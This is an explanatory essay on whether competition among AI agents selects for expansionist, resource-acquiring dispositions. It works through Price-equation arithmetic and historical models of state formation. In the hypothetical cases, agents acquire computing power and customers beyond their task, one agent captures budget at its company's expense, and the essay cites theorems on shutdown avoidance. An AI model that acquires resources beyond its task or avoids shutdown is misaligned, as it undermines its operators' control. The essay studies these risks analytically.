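# Whether competition among many AI systems selects for expansionist dispositions

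## What it means for competition to select a disposition

AI agents are programs, usually running on large language models, that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Companies run them in large numbers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it had roughly 10,000 agents working on one mathematical problem in September 2026. When many agents, or the firms behind them, compete for customers, money and computing power, the more successful ones come to make up more of the population. It is an open question whether this pushes AI systems toward acquiring ever more resources, whatever their designers wanted. Historians have long asked a similar question about states, and Peter Turchin's models of war among societies are one well-known answer.

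Competition selects a disposition when agents that have it last longer or leave more copies than others, which makes the disposition more common in the population. Suppose a hundred firms each run an agent that books freight, and every agent earns slightly more than it costs. Some agents hand the surplus to the firm's owners, while others spend it on renting more computing power and finding more customers. After a few years, agents of the second kind book most of the freight. This can happen even if nobody at the firms wanted an acquisitive industry and no agent has changed its behaviour since it started.

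An expansionist disposition is a stable tendency to acquire more resources or control than the present task or survival requires. Researchers can distinguish need from excess in practice. For example, *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, counts an attack on a neighbour as power-seeking if the attacker already has enough to live on, and as self-preservation if it needs the spoils to survive. An agent that buys computing power once because its user told it to has not shown a stable tendency. A cheap, accurate agent may spread simply because customers like it, without seeking to expand, so growth is not evidence of the disposition either.

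### Three ways an average can move

Suppose we measure the trait as the share of its surplus that an agent spends on acquisition. The average across all agents can rise through design, when operators rewrite their agents to spend more; through imitation, when firms see a rival prosper and copy its set-up; and through elimination, when agents that spend less on acquisition lose their customers and disappear, or grow more slowly than the rest.

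These processes differ in speed. In a companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of change: Darwinian, which works only through differences in growth; Lamarckian, which adds learning; and agent-directed, which adds a search for better behaviour. If learning is fast enough, agent-directed change takes the fewest generations on average to reach a demanding target, and Darwinian change takes the most. If real systems behave like the model, rewriting will change a population of AI agents more than bankruptcies will.

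Whether imitation is a form of selection depends on whether one counts agents or firms. When firm B replaces its own booking agent with a copy of firm A's, A's design gains a copy and B's loses one, which is selection among agents. But if one counts firms, there are still the same two, one of which has changed its behavior. Imitation is also hard to separate from design. Researchers on culture usually distinguish between learning from others and learning directly from one's surroundings, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) points out that most human learning is some of both, as when a developer studies a rival's agent before improving her own.

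### The conditions

The standard account of when natural selection occurs comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, whose paper *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ in form and behaviour, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations, so fitness is heritable. Fitness here means only how much a type contributes to the next round of the population. Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while all three principles hold.

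Two features of this list make it usable far from biology. Lewontin named no mechanism of inheritance, and expressly allowed cultural inheritance alongside genes. He also denied that scarcity is essential. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster, so plentiful computing power would not by itself prevent selection among AI systems. In 1999, however, Lewontin and Joseph Fracchia argued that culture has no real counterpart to reproduction or natural selection. That objection has some force against customs and ideas, which people reconstruct as they pass them on, but much less against a language model, because a computer can copy its parameters exactly.

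Still, the list is a rule of thumb. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thought it perhaps the most cited summary of the theory, but also described populations it doesn't cover, such as one whose variants leave the same average number of offspring but at different speeds. Another gap matters more for AI. The philosopher Samir Okasha identified it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains it. Suppose some acquisitive agents are popular and have many successors, but their operators retrain each successor until little of the old behaviour is left. The others are obscure and have few successors, all of which behave as they do. On average, acquisitive agents then multiply and their successors resemble them. But the population may not become more acquisitive, because that requires the agents that multiply to be the ones whose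 successors resemble them.

Lewontin's principles do not determine how a population will change, and selection can favour thrift just as well as expansion. For selection to favour expansion, agents must gain more from acquiring resources than they spend on it, and nobody can be taking those gains away. An agent that puts half its surplus into new servers has less to spend on low prices or careful work, and if the servers stand idle it will fall behind its competitors. Other firms, customers or a regulator may also shut down agents that grab too much. Lewontin's remarks on tumours illustrate what happens without such outside control. When tissue heals, certain cells divide faster than usual and then slow down once the repair is complete. In a tumour, the control that slows them has failed, and the fast-dividing cells crowd out the others.

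Put together, this gives five conditions for competition to select an expansionist disposition:

1. Systems differ in how much they seek resources.
2. Successors inherit the difference.
3. Systems that gain more resources leave more copies or last longer.
4. Taking resources pays more than it costs.
5. Nobody reliably punishes it.

The fourth and fifth conditions connect seeking to gaining, and the third connects gaining to multiplying. If any of these connections fails, the process stops. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition among developers already drives AI systems toward selfish behaviour. Anyone assessing that claim, or a similar one about firms or empires, can ask which of the five conditions hold and how strongly.

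### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory in London, found a formula that separates selection from everything else that changes an average. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

W ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

In this equation, z is the trait of one member of the population, and w is its fitness, the factor by which its type grows in one round. W is the average fitness, and ΔZ is the change in the average trait. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when members with more of the trait tend to grow more. In the last term, Δz is the difference in trait between a member and its successors, and E is the average over the population. The change in the average trait, multiplied by average fitness, equals a selection term (the covariance) plus a redesign term (the last term). Biologists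 call the redesign term "transmission" because in their field it mostly reflects what happens between parent and offspring.

Suppose that 50 of 100 agents spend 0.1 of their surplus on acquisition and grow by a factor of 1.1 per round, while the other 50 spend 0.5 and grow by a factor of 1.3. The trait z is the share spent on acquisition, and its average is 0.3. After one round, the first group has 55 agents and the second has 65, so the average trait is (55 × 0.1 + 65 × 0.5) / 120, or about 0.317. The equation gives the same result. The average of the growth factor w times z is 0.38, and the product of their separate averages is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, so the covariance is 0.02. Dividing by the average growth factor of 1.2 gives a rise of about 0.0167. No agent's trait changed, so the redesign term is zero and the whole rise is due to selection.

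If the operators now trim the trait by 0.02 in every successor, the redesign term is 1.2 × (−0.02) = −0.024, the two terms sum to −0.004, and the average falls from 0.300 to 0.297. Selection is as strong as before, but the trimming hides its effect on the average. Okasha treats even an exact cancellation as natural selection, and the practical reason to agree is that the average will start to climb as soon as the operators stop trimming.

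Punishment works through the other term. Suppose a regulator shuts down one in five acquisitive agents, which lowers the acquisitive type's growth factor from 1.3 to 1.04. The thrifty type now grows faster, and the average falls to 0.294 without anyone redesigning an agent.

If left alone for ten rounds, the original population reaches an average of about 0.44. The average can never pass 0.5, because selection among existing types only changes their proportions. An agent more acquisitive than any already present has to come from redesign, deliberate or accidental. The pace of selection also depends on how much the agents vary. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) shows that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line relating fitness to the trait, which is 0.04 × 0.5 in the example. If every agent spends the same share, the variance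 is zero and selection cannot change the average.

The Price equation does not forecast anything, because it is an identity, true of any population by the definitions of its terms. Critics have compared it to a footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison and replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. The equation is useful for AI because it counts the effect of redesign separately from the effect of selection, so anyone who uses the full equation has to consider both. Much applied work keeps the selection term and drops the other. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) identifies this omission as one source of the criticism such work attracts. The omission would be worse with AI, where the redesign term may well be the larger of the two. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution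 for self-designing AIs*, observes that mutations in DNA are small and random, whereas an AI system that designs its successor makes large, directed changes.

The covariance also doesn't show why a trait spreads. Suppose the acquisitive booking agents happen to run on a newer model that makes fewer mistakes, and customers choose them for their accuracy. The selection term is still 0.02, but acquisitiveness is then a correlated trait, which spreads only because the agents that have it are also more accurate. It will stop spreading once somebody builds an agent that is accurate and thrifty. Testing whether acquisitiveness itself helps agents spread requires comparing agents that differ in acquisitiveness but are equally accurate, and a record of which agents spread rarely allows that.

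### What gets selected

So far the population has consisted of agents, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that varies, persists and passes on its traits. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) mentions that economists have used the Price equation to model how firms evolve. Four kinds of unit matter most here.

| Unit | How its traits pass on | What success looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Copying its parameters; training a new model on its outputs | More running copies, more computing time |
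| An agent's instructions and tools | Reuse by the operator; imitation by rivals | More deployments |
| A firm | Routines, staff, imitation by competitors | Survival, market share |
| A state | Laws, schooling, conquest, imitation by neighbours | Survival, territory, population |

The unit of selection could be defined more finely. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, includes a system's components, its learning rules and the conditions of its deployment among the things that could evolve.

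Whether competition can select for a disposition depends on which units are being compared. Ten thousand copies of one model with the same instructions provide no variation in the model's traits for selection to act on. If a rival company fields a different model, the variation is between the two models rather than among the 10,000 agents. Philosophers of biology draw a related distinction between replicators, which are copied, and interactors, which succeed or fail as wholes in their environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* traces the term "interactor" to David Hull. A firm is an interactor. If it goes bankrupt, other firms may keep running the same model unchanged, so an aggressive firm's bankruptcy does not by itself remove aggressive agents.

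Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. Lewontin described a mutant form of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle multiplies inside the cell at the expense of the normal one. A fungus left with only the abnormal kind dies, so selection between fungi checks the particle's spread within them. An agent that is good at winning budget from its colleagues could spread through a company in the same way while driving the company toward ruin. Whether the industry as a whole then became more acquisitive would depend on how fast such companies failed compared with how fast such agents spread inside them. Lewontin warned, though, that in 1970 there was plenty of theory about selection above and below the individual and almost no direct evidence for it. His warning also applies to explanations that attribute the habits of a firm or a state to the extinction of rivals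 that lacked them.

### Selection without a planner

A better-known argument, instrumental convergence, raises a similar worry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in 2012 as the claim that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Several researchers have since offered theorems in support. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the claim confuses what would help an agent reach its goals with what the agent will do. Money would serve many of his own goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To support a prediction of catastrophe, the argument must also show that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and the theorems do not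 show this. A result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, for example, bears most directly on keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the systems, although we want to know how systems will behave given their designers' choices.

Selection does not require the agent to reason this way. A booking program with a fixed rule to spend half its profit on advertising makes no plans, but it will still spread under the five conditions. Lo and Zhao stress that AI systems whose behaviour leads to more copying can become more common without any intention to reproduce. By contrast, selection cannot act on a single planner with no rivals or successors, however capable it is, so either argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

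Even if today's models have no expansionist drives, we therefore still need to ask whether populations of AI agents are coming under selection of their own. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects instrumental convergence and holds that language models have no drive toward dominance or resources. On this account, natural selection gave such drives to living things, which must keep themselves going or die, while a language model takes its goals from the user's prompt. If drives for resources do come from selection, it becomes more important to find out whether AI agents are subject to it.

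Thorstad's objection about designers does apply here. Leaving the people who retrain, restrict and switch off AI systems out of a selection argument amounts to setting the redesign term to zero and assuming the fifth condition. In the freight example, a cut of 0.02 per round was enough to reverse the result.

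## How war among societies favoured institutions that grew

States are the best-studied case of rivalry producing large, acquisitive organisations. Ten thousand years ago people lived in societies of hundreds or a few thousand, and today some states govern more than a billion people. Several scholars attribute much of this growth to war between neighbours, and their explanations work even if no founder wanted a large state.

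### What happened to the losers

In 1970 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that the rise of a state in a farming region depended on whether people who lost a war could leave. In the Amazon basin a defeated village could move away and clear new forest, so war scattered people without subjecting them. The valleys of coastal Peru are narrow, with desert on either side, mountains behind and the sea in front. Once farmers had filled such a valley, the losers of a war had nowhere to go. They stayed, paid tribute to the winners and in time became their subjects. Over many generations villages merged into chiefdoms, and chiefdoms into a state. The fourth of the five conditions, that the gains from taking exceed the losses, therefore depended on geography, because a victory was worth much more if the defeated stayed and could be taxed.

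The sociologist Charles Tilly described a similar process in Europe. A ruler who wanted to beat a rival needed soldiers, and to pay them he had to tax or borrow. That required officials, land surveys and courts. Most of these outlasted the war and allowed the ruler to fight a bigger one next time. Rulers who raised less money tended to lose territory to rulers who raised more. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, though a few very small ones survived. The winners built modern states as a by-product of trying to win the next war, and hardly any of them had planned to.

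Carneiro and Tilly both assumed that villages and rulers would fight when they could gain by it, and thought that organisation was what needed explaining. The same is true of most work on cultural group selection, the theory that customs and institutions spread because the groups that have them outlast, conquer or are imitated by other groups. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson developed the theory, and Turchin applied it to states. Groups differ in their customs, and children and newcomers learn the local ones, so the differences last even when people move between groups. Some customs help a group to win, and the losers then die out, join the winners or copy them.

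Extinction removes a custom along with the people who had it, while absorption puts the survivors under the winners' customs. Copying leaves the losing society in place with a new institution, which counts as redesign if societies are the units of selection. *Rise of the war machines* describes how weapons were copied. Once a military technology had proved effective, nearby societies had to adopt it or risk their existence. Mounted warfare spread this way among nomads and farming states.

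Boyd, Richerson and Turchin wanted to explain institutions that benefit a large society but disadvantage the people who maintain them. A state works better if its ethnic groups trust one another, for example, but a group that trusts everybody is easily exploited by one that helps only its own members, as an ethnic mafia does. Free-riding therefore erodes trust within a society. Trust can still spread if societies without it lose wars often enough.

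Some researchers doubt that there is anything here to explain. Tooby and Cosmides (2016) argue that intelligence, language and culture let individuals cooperate to their own advantage, and that the supposed anomalies come from overly crude models of reciprocity. *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* (2016) draws on fieldwork in two regions where many ethnic groups live side by side. Its evidence did not support the predictions that the cultural group is the unit that evolves and that selection makes culture more uniform. The proponents' reply, *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*, applies to groups the three principles that Lewontin drew from Darwin. It adds that most of the commentators accepted some role for the process. The logic is hard to dispute, but quantitative evidence is needed to establish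 how strong the process was.

### A simulated Old World

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, simulated the theory and compared the results with history. They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres and simulated the 2,647 farming squares from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Each starts as an independent polity, a self-governing society of any size. Few start with any "ultrasocial" traits, the paper's term for burdensome norms and institutions that let very large groups cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy or a religion open to everyone.

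Each year every square on a border gets one chance to attack in a randomly chosen direction. If the square it faces belongs to another polity, war breaks out with a fixed probability P. The attacker's power is

A = 1 + βUS

where S is the number of squares in the polity, U is their average number of ultrasocial traits, and β sets how much these matter. The defender's power D follows the same formula, with a bonus for high ground. If the attacker is the weaker side, the attack fails and nothing changes. Otherwise it succeeds with probability (A − D)/(A + D), so an attacker with power 6 takes a square from a defender with power 4 one time in five.

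The winner annexes the square. The square may also take on the attacking square's whole set of ultrasocial traits, losing any that the attacking square lacks. This copying represents conversion, assimilation, expulsion or massacre. Between wars, squares lose ultrasocial traits much more often than they gain them, which represents the difficulty of maintaining them. Any polity may also break up into single squares in any year. The risk rises with its size and falls with its average number of ultrasocial traits.

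The steppe matters because its horse-riding nomads made war more intense. Chariots, mounted archery, heavy cavalry and stirrups spread outward from the Eurasian grasslands, so the simulation starts with military technology in the farming squares next to the steppe and lets it spread from neighbour to neighbour. This technology makes conquerors more likely to replace the culture of the people they conquer, but it does not help them win, because it is not part of the formula for power. Of the five conditions, it strengthens inheritance, because a victory spreads the victor's institutions only if the conquered square adopts them.

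To test the simulation, the team mapped every historical polity larger than about 100,000 square kilometres at 100-year intervals. They then calculated how often each square lay inside such a polity during each of the three millennia, which gave 7,941 values for the simulation to predict. In the simulation, as in history, large states first appeared in Mesopotamia, Egypt and North China. The team also ran versions of the simulation with one component switched off or changed.

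| Version of the model | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
| Mountains give no protection | 48% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |
| Military technology does not affect cultural replacement | 16% |

In the version of the model shown in the last row, polities still fight and conquerors still replace the culture of some of the people they defeat, but better weapons no longer make that replacement more likely. The fall from 65% to 16% therefore supports the narrower claim that large states arose where conquest was most likely to wipe out the losers' institutions.

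### Cohesion or expansion?

Every polity in this simulation is equally willing to attack. The probability of attack, P, is the same for every border square on the map, so a large polity attacks more often than a small one only because its border is longer. Since willingness to attack doesn't vary, selection cannot act on it. The model therefore shows selection for institutions that hold large groups together, but not for a wish to expand. An attacker also loses nothing when an attack fails.

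Testing whether competition selects for expansion would require a second trait. One would let P differ between polities, pass it on to conquered squares, penalise failed attacks, and see whether the average P rose. It might well rise, since a polity that never attacks never gains a square, but it might fall if the penalty were large enough. Because the 2013 model had no such trait, its results are compatible with either outcome.

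Thomas (2014), in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?*, argued that even the claim about institutions goes too far. In the code, an ultrasocial trait is a 1 in a list of ones and zeros, and more ones make a polity stronger. Thomas objected that the ones could stand for any asset or knowledge that gives a region influence, and that "warfare" could equally be colonisation or migration. Turchin's team replied that ultrasocial traits are special because they benefit the whole society but burden its parts. The simulation represents that burden by making squares lose the traits at a high rate. But any source of strength that decays without upkeep and that conquerors bring with them would behave the same way, so Thomas is right that the labels are more specific than the code justifies.

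Thomas also complained that the team had not tested the model against a real rival. He proposed one in which social complexity spreads along trade routes from the Nile, Mesopotamia, the Indus and North China, without war. In *How Do You Eat an Elephant?*, Turchin answered that the paper had tested the model against three alternatives. He added that Thomas's proposal would assume the early civilisations from the start, whereas in the simulation all regions start alike and the early centres emerge by themselves. The second answer is good. The first is weaker, because the three alternatives were the same model with a component removed or changed, so beating them is little evidence that the model would beat a different kind of explanation.

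*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett 2022) describes a different kind of model that has since done at least as well. Its simulation has no ultrasocial traits, and all states follow the same rules for expansion. A state annexes a region when it can bring 20% more warriors there than the occupier can. When its warrior class nears the largest size the land can support, the state splits in a civil war. States differ only in military efficiency, which is roughly how far from home they can supply an army, and they raise it whenever they face a more efficient rival. The first such rivals are nomads with cavalry, so the nomads' neighbours raise their efficiency first, followed by those neighbours' own neighbours.

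This model explains 73% of the variation across the map. The comparison with 65% isn't quite fair, because Bennett starts the first states in their historical locations and sets the dates of several technical advances in advance. But Bennett's model reproduces the sudden growth of the largest states around 600 BCE, which the 2013 model misses, and it doesn't generate thousands of tiny, short-lived states as the 2013 model does. Selection still operates in Bennett's simulation, since efficient states annex inefficient ones and breakaway states inherit their parent's efficiency. However, every increase in efficiency begins as a response to a rival, so it belongs to the redesign term of the Price equation. A good match to the map of past empires therefore can't show how much of their growth came from eliminating badly organised states and how much from states learning under threat.

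### Testing rival explanations on historical data

The Seshat databank, which Turchin helped set up, allows a different test, based on real societies. It codes historical and archaeological evidence into variables such as the number of administrative levels or the presence of markets. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, used its records of 373 societies from 35 regions, dating from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They measured three outcomes: a society's scale (its population, territory and largest settlement), its levels of hierarchy, and the sophistication of its government. They tested which of 17 variables predicted each outcome a century later, after accounting for its current level.

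The 17 variables stood for the main theories of how states arose. Some theories hold that states grew because they solved practical problems, such as irrigation, trade or storing grain. Others hold that class conflict, religion or war with outsiders drove their growth. The team tried more than 100,000 combinations of these variables. The joint spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor for each of the three outcomes. Productive agriculture and a long history of farming also predicted all three, though the history of farming predicted government only weakly. A broader count of military technologies helped predict hierarchy and government, but its effect on scale was not statistically significant.

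Models that combined agriculture with the practical-problem variables did much worse on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra variables. A gap of 10 points normally leaves the weaker model with almost no support, and these gaps ranged from 23 to 63. Cavalry also had a large effect. The arrival of both iron and cavalry adds 0.32 units by the next century in the fitted equation for scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference in size, so size roughly doubles. Empires of around three million square kilometres appeared in each major region of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry did.

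The war variables record which weapons and defences were in use, as a sign of how dangerous the region was. As in the 2013 simulation, they do not measure any society's desire for conquest. A kingdom that built walls and raised cavalry only to keep raiders out would score as highly as one that used its cavalry to annex its neighbours.

The economist Oded Galor doubts that such data can show even that war caused cooperation. His *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation* (2026) criticises Turchin's 2025 analysis of the same databank on three grounds that apply here too. The data contain no direct measure of cooperation. Societies that war destroyed have left fewer records than those it strengthened. And good organisation may have led societies to fight more, rather than the other way round.

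The 2022 paper has a reasonable answer to the last point. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare, and agrarian empires such as China had trouble getting enough horses, so the growth of large states can hardly explain where cavalry came from. The team also found that a society's size and government did not predict its later military technology. Something else that spread from the steppe with cavalry might still have helped states grow, but simple reverse causation looks unlikely. A bigger problem is that the evidence is thinnest for the societies that disappeared, which have to be compared with the survivors to show that war selected well-organised societies.

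Researchers have also disputed the coding. Tosh and colleagues questioned the Seshat team's claim that a single dimension captures most of the variation in social complexity, citing a study by Chick that had found a second one. In *Reply to Tosh et al*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2018) responded that Chick's sample consists mostly of small societies, and that the study's second dimension separates mobile foragers from farmers and has little to do with organisation. Missing data was a more serious problem. An earlier Seshat study, on belief in moralising gods, had treated gaps in the record as evidence that the belief was absent. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that its conclusion depended on this choice, and its authors retracted it in 2021. The 2022 analysis instead fills each gap with several plausible values and accounts for the resulting uncertainty.

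### When hostility can evolve

The well-known model in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) does let the willingness to fight vary. It simulates bands of foragers in the late Ice Age and the early millennia after it. Each person inherits two traits independently. Altruists help their group at some loss to themselves. Parochial people are hostile to outsiders, while tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with them. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic fight, because a selfish person won't risk death for the group, even if he is hostile to outsiders.

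Within a group, altruism and parochialism are both handicaps. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, but shares it with 25 others and gets back less than 0.001. A parochial person misses out on trade and mutual help with other groups, which can be worth up to 0.026 to a tolerant person. If groups never fought, selection would favour people who were tolerant and selfish.

Choi and Bowles's *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) sets out the program's steps and describes how war changes this. The program starts with 20 groups of 26 people, all tolerant and selfish, so the other types first appear through mutation. In each generation, groups meet in pairs. The more parochial members they have, the more likely the meeting is to turn hostile, and a hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference in their shares of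 fighters. If fighters make up 60% of one group and 40% of the other, a hostile meeting leads to war one time in five. The stronger group wins 60% of such wars, and the rest end in a draw. In either case, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. After a defeat, half of the losing group's remaining members also die, and children of the winners take their places.

Over many generations, the simulated population spends most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful one, about 4% of people are fighters and 24% of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike one, two-thirds are fighters and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. Altruism and hostility could spread only together. They did so because evenly matched groups avoid war, so groups with many fighters mostly fight, and replace, groups with few. At most points in the simulation, a person who became a fighter would expect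 to leave fewer descendants, even allowing for their group's better chance of victory.

This comes closer to selection for expansion than anything in the models of states, because the hostile trait is heritable, varies from person to person and spreads through conquest. It still isn't selection for expansion, because parochial people shun and attack outsiders but don't seek more land than they need, even though their group gets the losers' land when it wins. Competition also doesn't always favour them. The same costs, benefits and group sizes can sustain either a peaceful population or a warlike one, and chance can tip a population either way.

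The model's realism depends partly on how deadly ancient war was. In its warlike state, 3.6% of the population die in war each generation. This is less than a third of the rate Choi and Bowles draw from archaeological and ethnographic evidence, so the result does not depend on an exaggerated death rate. No one has found genes for these traits, however, and Choi and Bowles note that teaching and experience can readily redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders, so an account of modern behaviour would have to include learning.

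### How fast group selection can work

Group selection can be slow even where the conditions for it hold. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated its speed from ethnographers' records of New Guinea. Warfare there was severe, and among the Mae Enga, a highland people, about 35% of men died of causes connected with war. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that the study found between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the people, with a median of 16.7%.

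By a rough calculation, these rates imply that a useful custom would take centuries to spread. Suppose that only clans without the custom die out, and that the surviving clans fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. At the median rate, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows each generation by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.167), or 1.2. For the custom to spread from 10% of clans to 90%, that ratio has to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, which takes 24 generations, or about 600 years. It takes about 300 years at the highest rate and almost 7,000 at the lowest. These assumptions favour rapid spread, because real clans also died out for reasons unrelated to their customs. Soltis and his colleagues concluded that a single beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

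Turchin thinks even the clan figures overstate how much selection there was. When a Mae Enga clan lost a war, most of its members scattered and joined relatives in other clans, which usually had the same language and customs, so the clan's culture survived. New Guinea still has more than a thousand languages, a sign that whole cultures rarely replaced one another. Turchin uses this to explain why one of the most warlike places on record, with farming almost as old as the Middle East's, produced no large states. Its mountains and forests kept war local, between clans that hardly differed, which left selection few differences to act on.

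Copying can be faster, because a society doesn't have to die for its institutions to change. Boyd and Richerson argued in 2002 that a useful custom can spread quickly if people imitate neighbours who are doing better. The first very large empires also appeared only three or four centuries after cavalry arrived, which is less than the 500-year minimum, even though many institutions had to change in that time.

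The limit that Soltis and his co-authors calculated is a number of generations, and it comes to centuries only because a human generation lasts about 25 years. A company that replaces its software agents every month would go through 24 generations in two years.

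## When expansion did not pay for states

Turchin's simulation and Tilly's history explain how war produced larger states, but they don't show whether states benefited from trying to expand. Napoleon's France overran much of Europe and had lost nearly all of its gains by 1815. Switzerland has fought no foreign war since then and has outlasted the Habsburg, Ottoman and Russian empires. Political scientists have long argued about which of these cases is typical, and several have tested the question on large samples of states.

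### Offensive and defensive realism

Realists in international relations start from the observation that no government stands above states to protect them from one another. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer sets out a theory he calls offensive realism, which holds that great powers will seek as much power as they can get. He reasons that any state strong enough to defend itself can also attack, and that nobody can know what a neighbour will want in twenty years. In his view, the safest position is to be so strong that nobody dares attack, so a great power has reason to keep growing until it dominates its region. He adds that aggression often works, citing a count in which the side that started the war won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980.

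Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), held that states want security more than power, and that when one state becomes threatening, others have a reason to stop it. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, describes two ways they can do this. They can build up their own capabilities (internal balancing) or form alliances (external balancing). Defensive realists such as Robert Jervis and Jack Snyder conclude that restraint often keeps a state safer than conquest does. Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler each provoked a coalition that defeated him.

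Mearsheimer replies that balancing is slow because each threatened state would rather leave the fighting to another, so an expanding state may win before the coalition forms. Much of the dispute is therefore about the last of the five conditions, whether anyone reliably punishes those who take from others. Both men were describing what rulers have reason to do, but Waltz also expected selection to shape how states behave. In his account, states that compete badly fall behind whatever their rulers think, and the others copy the successful ones. Records of which states survived bear directly on that idea.

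### Which European states survived

In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson (2016) mapped every European state from 1100 to 1790. He counted a territory as a state if it had its own executive, could tax, and was not under foreign military occupation. This definition includes hundreds of free cities, bishoprics and small principalities that earlier studies of great powers left out.

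The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, as one would expect if war favoured large states, but a few very large states account for that rise. Small states were also more likely to survive. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th percentile. Abramson found no sign that this relationship changed with the military revolution that historians date to these centuries, which brought siege guns, costly fortifications and larger armies, and which many scholars thought had doomed small states.

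Abramson's explanation is that before mass conscription, a rich city could hire an army. In the fifteenth century, Venice's revenue was 60% greater than France's and more than double England's. To test whether cities caused small states and not the reverse, Abramson used chance variation in climate, which made some areas better at growing wheat and so at feeding towns. Small independent states followed where towns grew for this reason.

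Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, replied that Abramson had measured size and survival without looking at wars. They matched his borders to a list of 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790 and sorted each transfer of land by whether the two states had just fought each other. Larger states gained land much faster in wartime than in peacetime, and states that started wars tended to be the ones that gained. The survival result also changed, because small states were far more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime, while large states disappeared more often in peacetime, partly because of dynastic unions, in which one ruler acquired another's realm by marriage or inheritance.

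The two papers also measure different things. Cederman and his colleagues used the chance that two randomly chosen points in Europe belong to the same state, which rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. If a continent has 100 equal provinces split evenly among 20 states, that chance is 20 × 0.05², or 0.05. If one state then grows to 90 provinces by conquest and ten others keep one each, the chance rises to 0.9² + 10 × 0.01², or about 0.81, while the median state shrinks from five provinces to one. Most states can therefore be small even when an expander holds most of the land. Abramson's data show that small size did not prevent states from surviving, and the reply shows that war moved land toward states that were already large.

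Neither result isolates an expansionist disposition. Size is a poor proxy for it, since a small state may be more intent on expanding than a large one. The land a state had already won in war is a better proxy, and Cederman and colleagues found that it predicted further wartime gains. But when they controlled for fixed differences between states, the effect became too small to distinguish from zero. Those differences could be in how strongly states were disposed to expand, or in advantages such as a defensible position or good tax officials. The effect did survive a similar test on pairs of states, which suggests that conquest sometimes leads to further conquest.

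### Why leagues of cities lost out

If small states could survive, it is less obvious why the sovereign territorial state, with one central authority inside fixed borders, became the norm. Medieval Europe had alternatives such as the Hanseatic League, which joined trading cities around the Baltic and the North Sea, and the Swabian League, which joined towns in southern Germany.

These leagues had money and soldiers, but could not make their members act together. In 1385 the Swabian league raised more than 12,000 infantry and 1,200 cavalry, an army as large as a major power's. Three years later it lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller force of lords, partly because, as Abramson recounts, some forty commissioners from the cities had to agree to each manoeuvre. When the Hanseatic League fought the Danish crown in the 1360s, it could not compel all its cities to take part. Its harshest penalty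 for a city that refused to pay was expulsion.

Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, attributes the success of territorial states to their having a central ruler with final authority. Such a ruler could standardise weights and measures, which made trade easier and also increased the state's capacity for war. The ruler could also make promises to foreigners that bound everyone at home, which a league could not, so other rulers preferred to deal with states like their own. On this account, competition rewarded the ability to command and to keep agreements, and a territorial state could have both without wanting more land.

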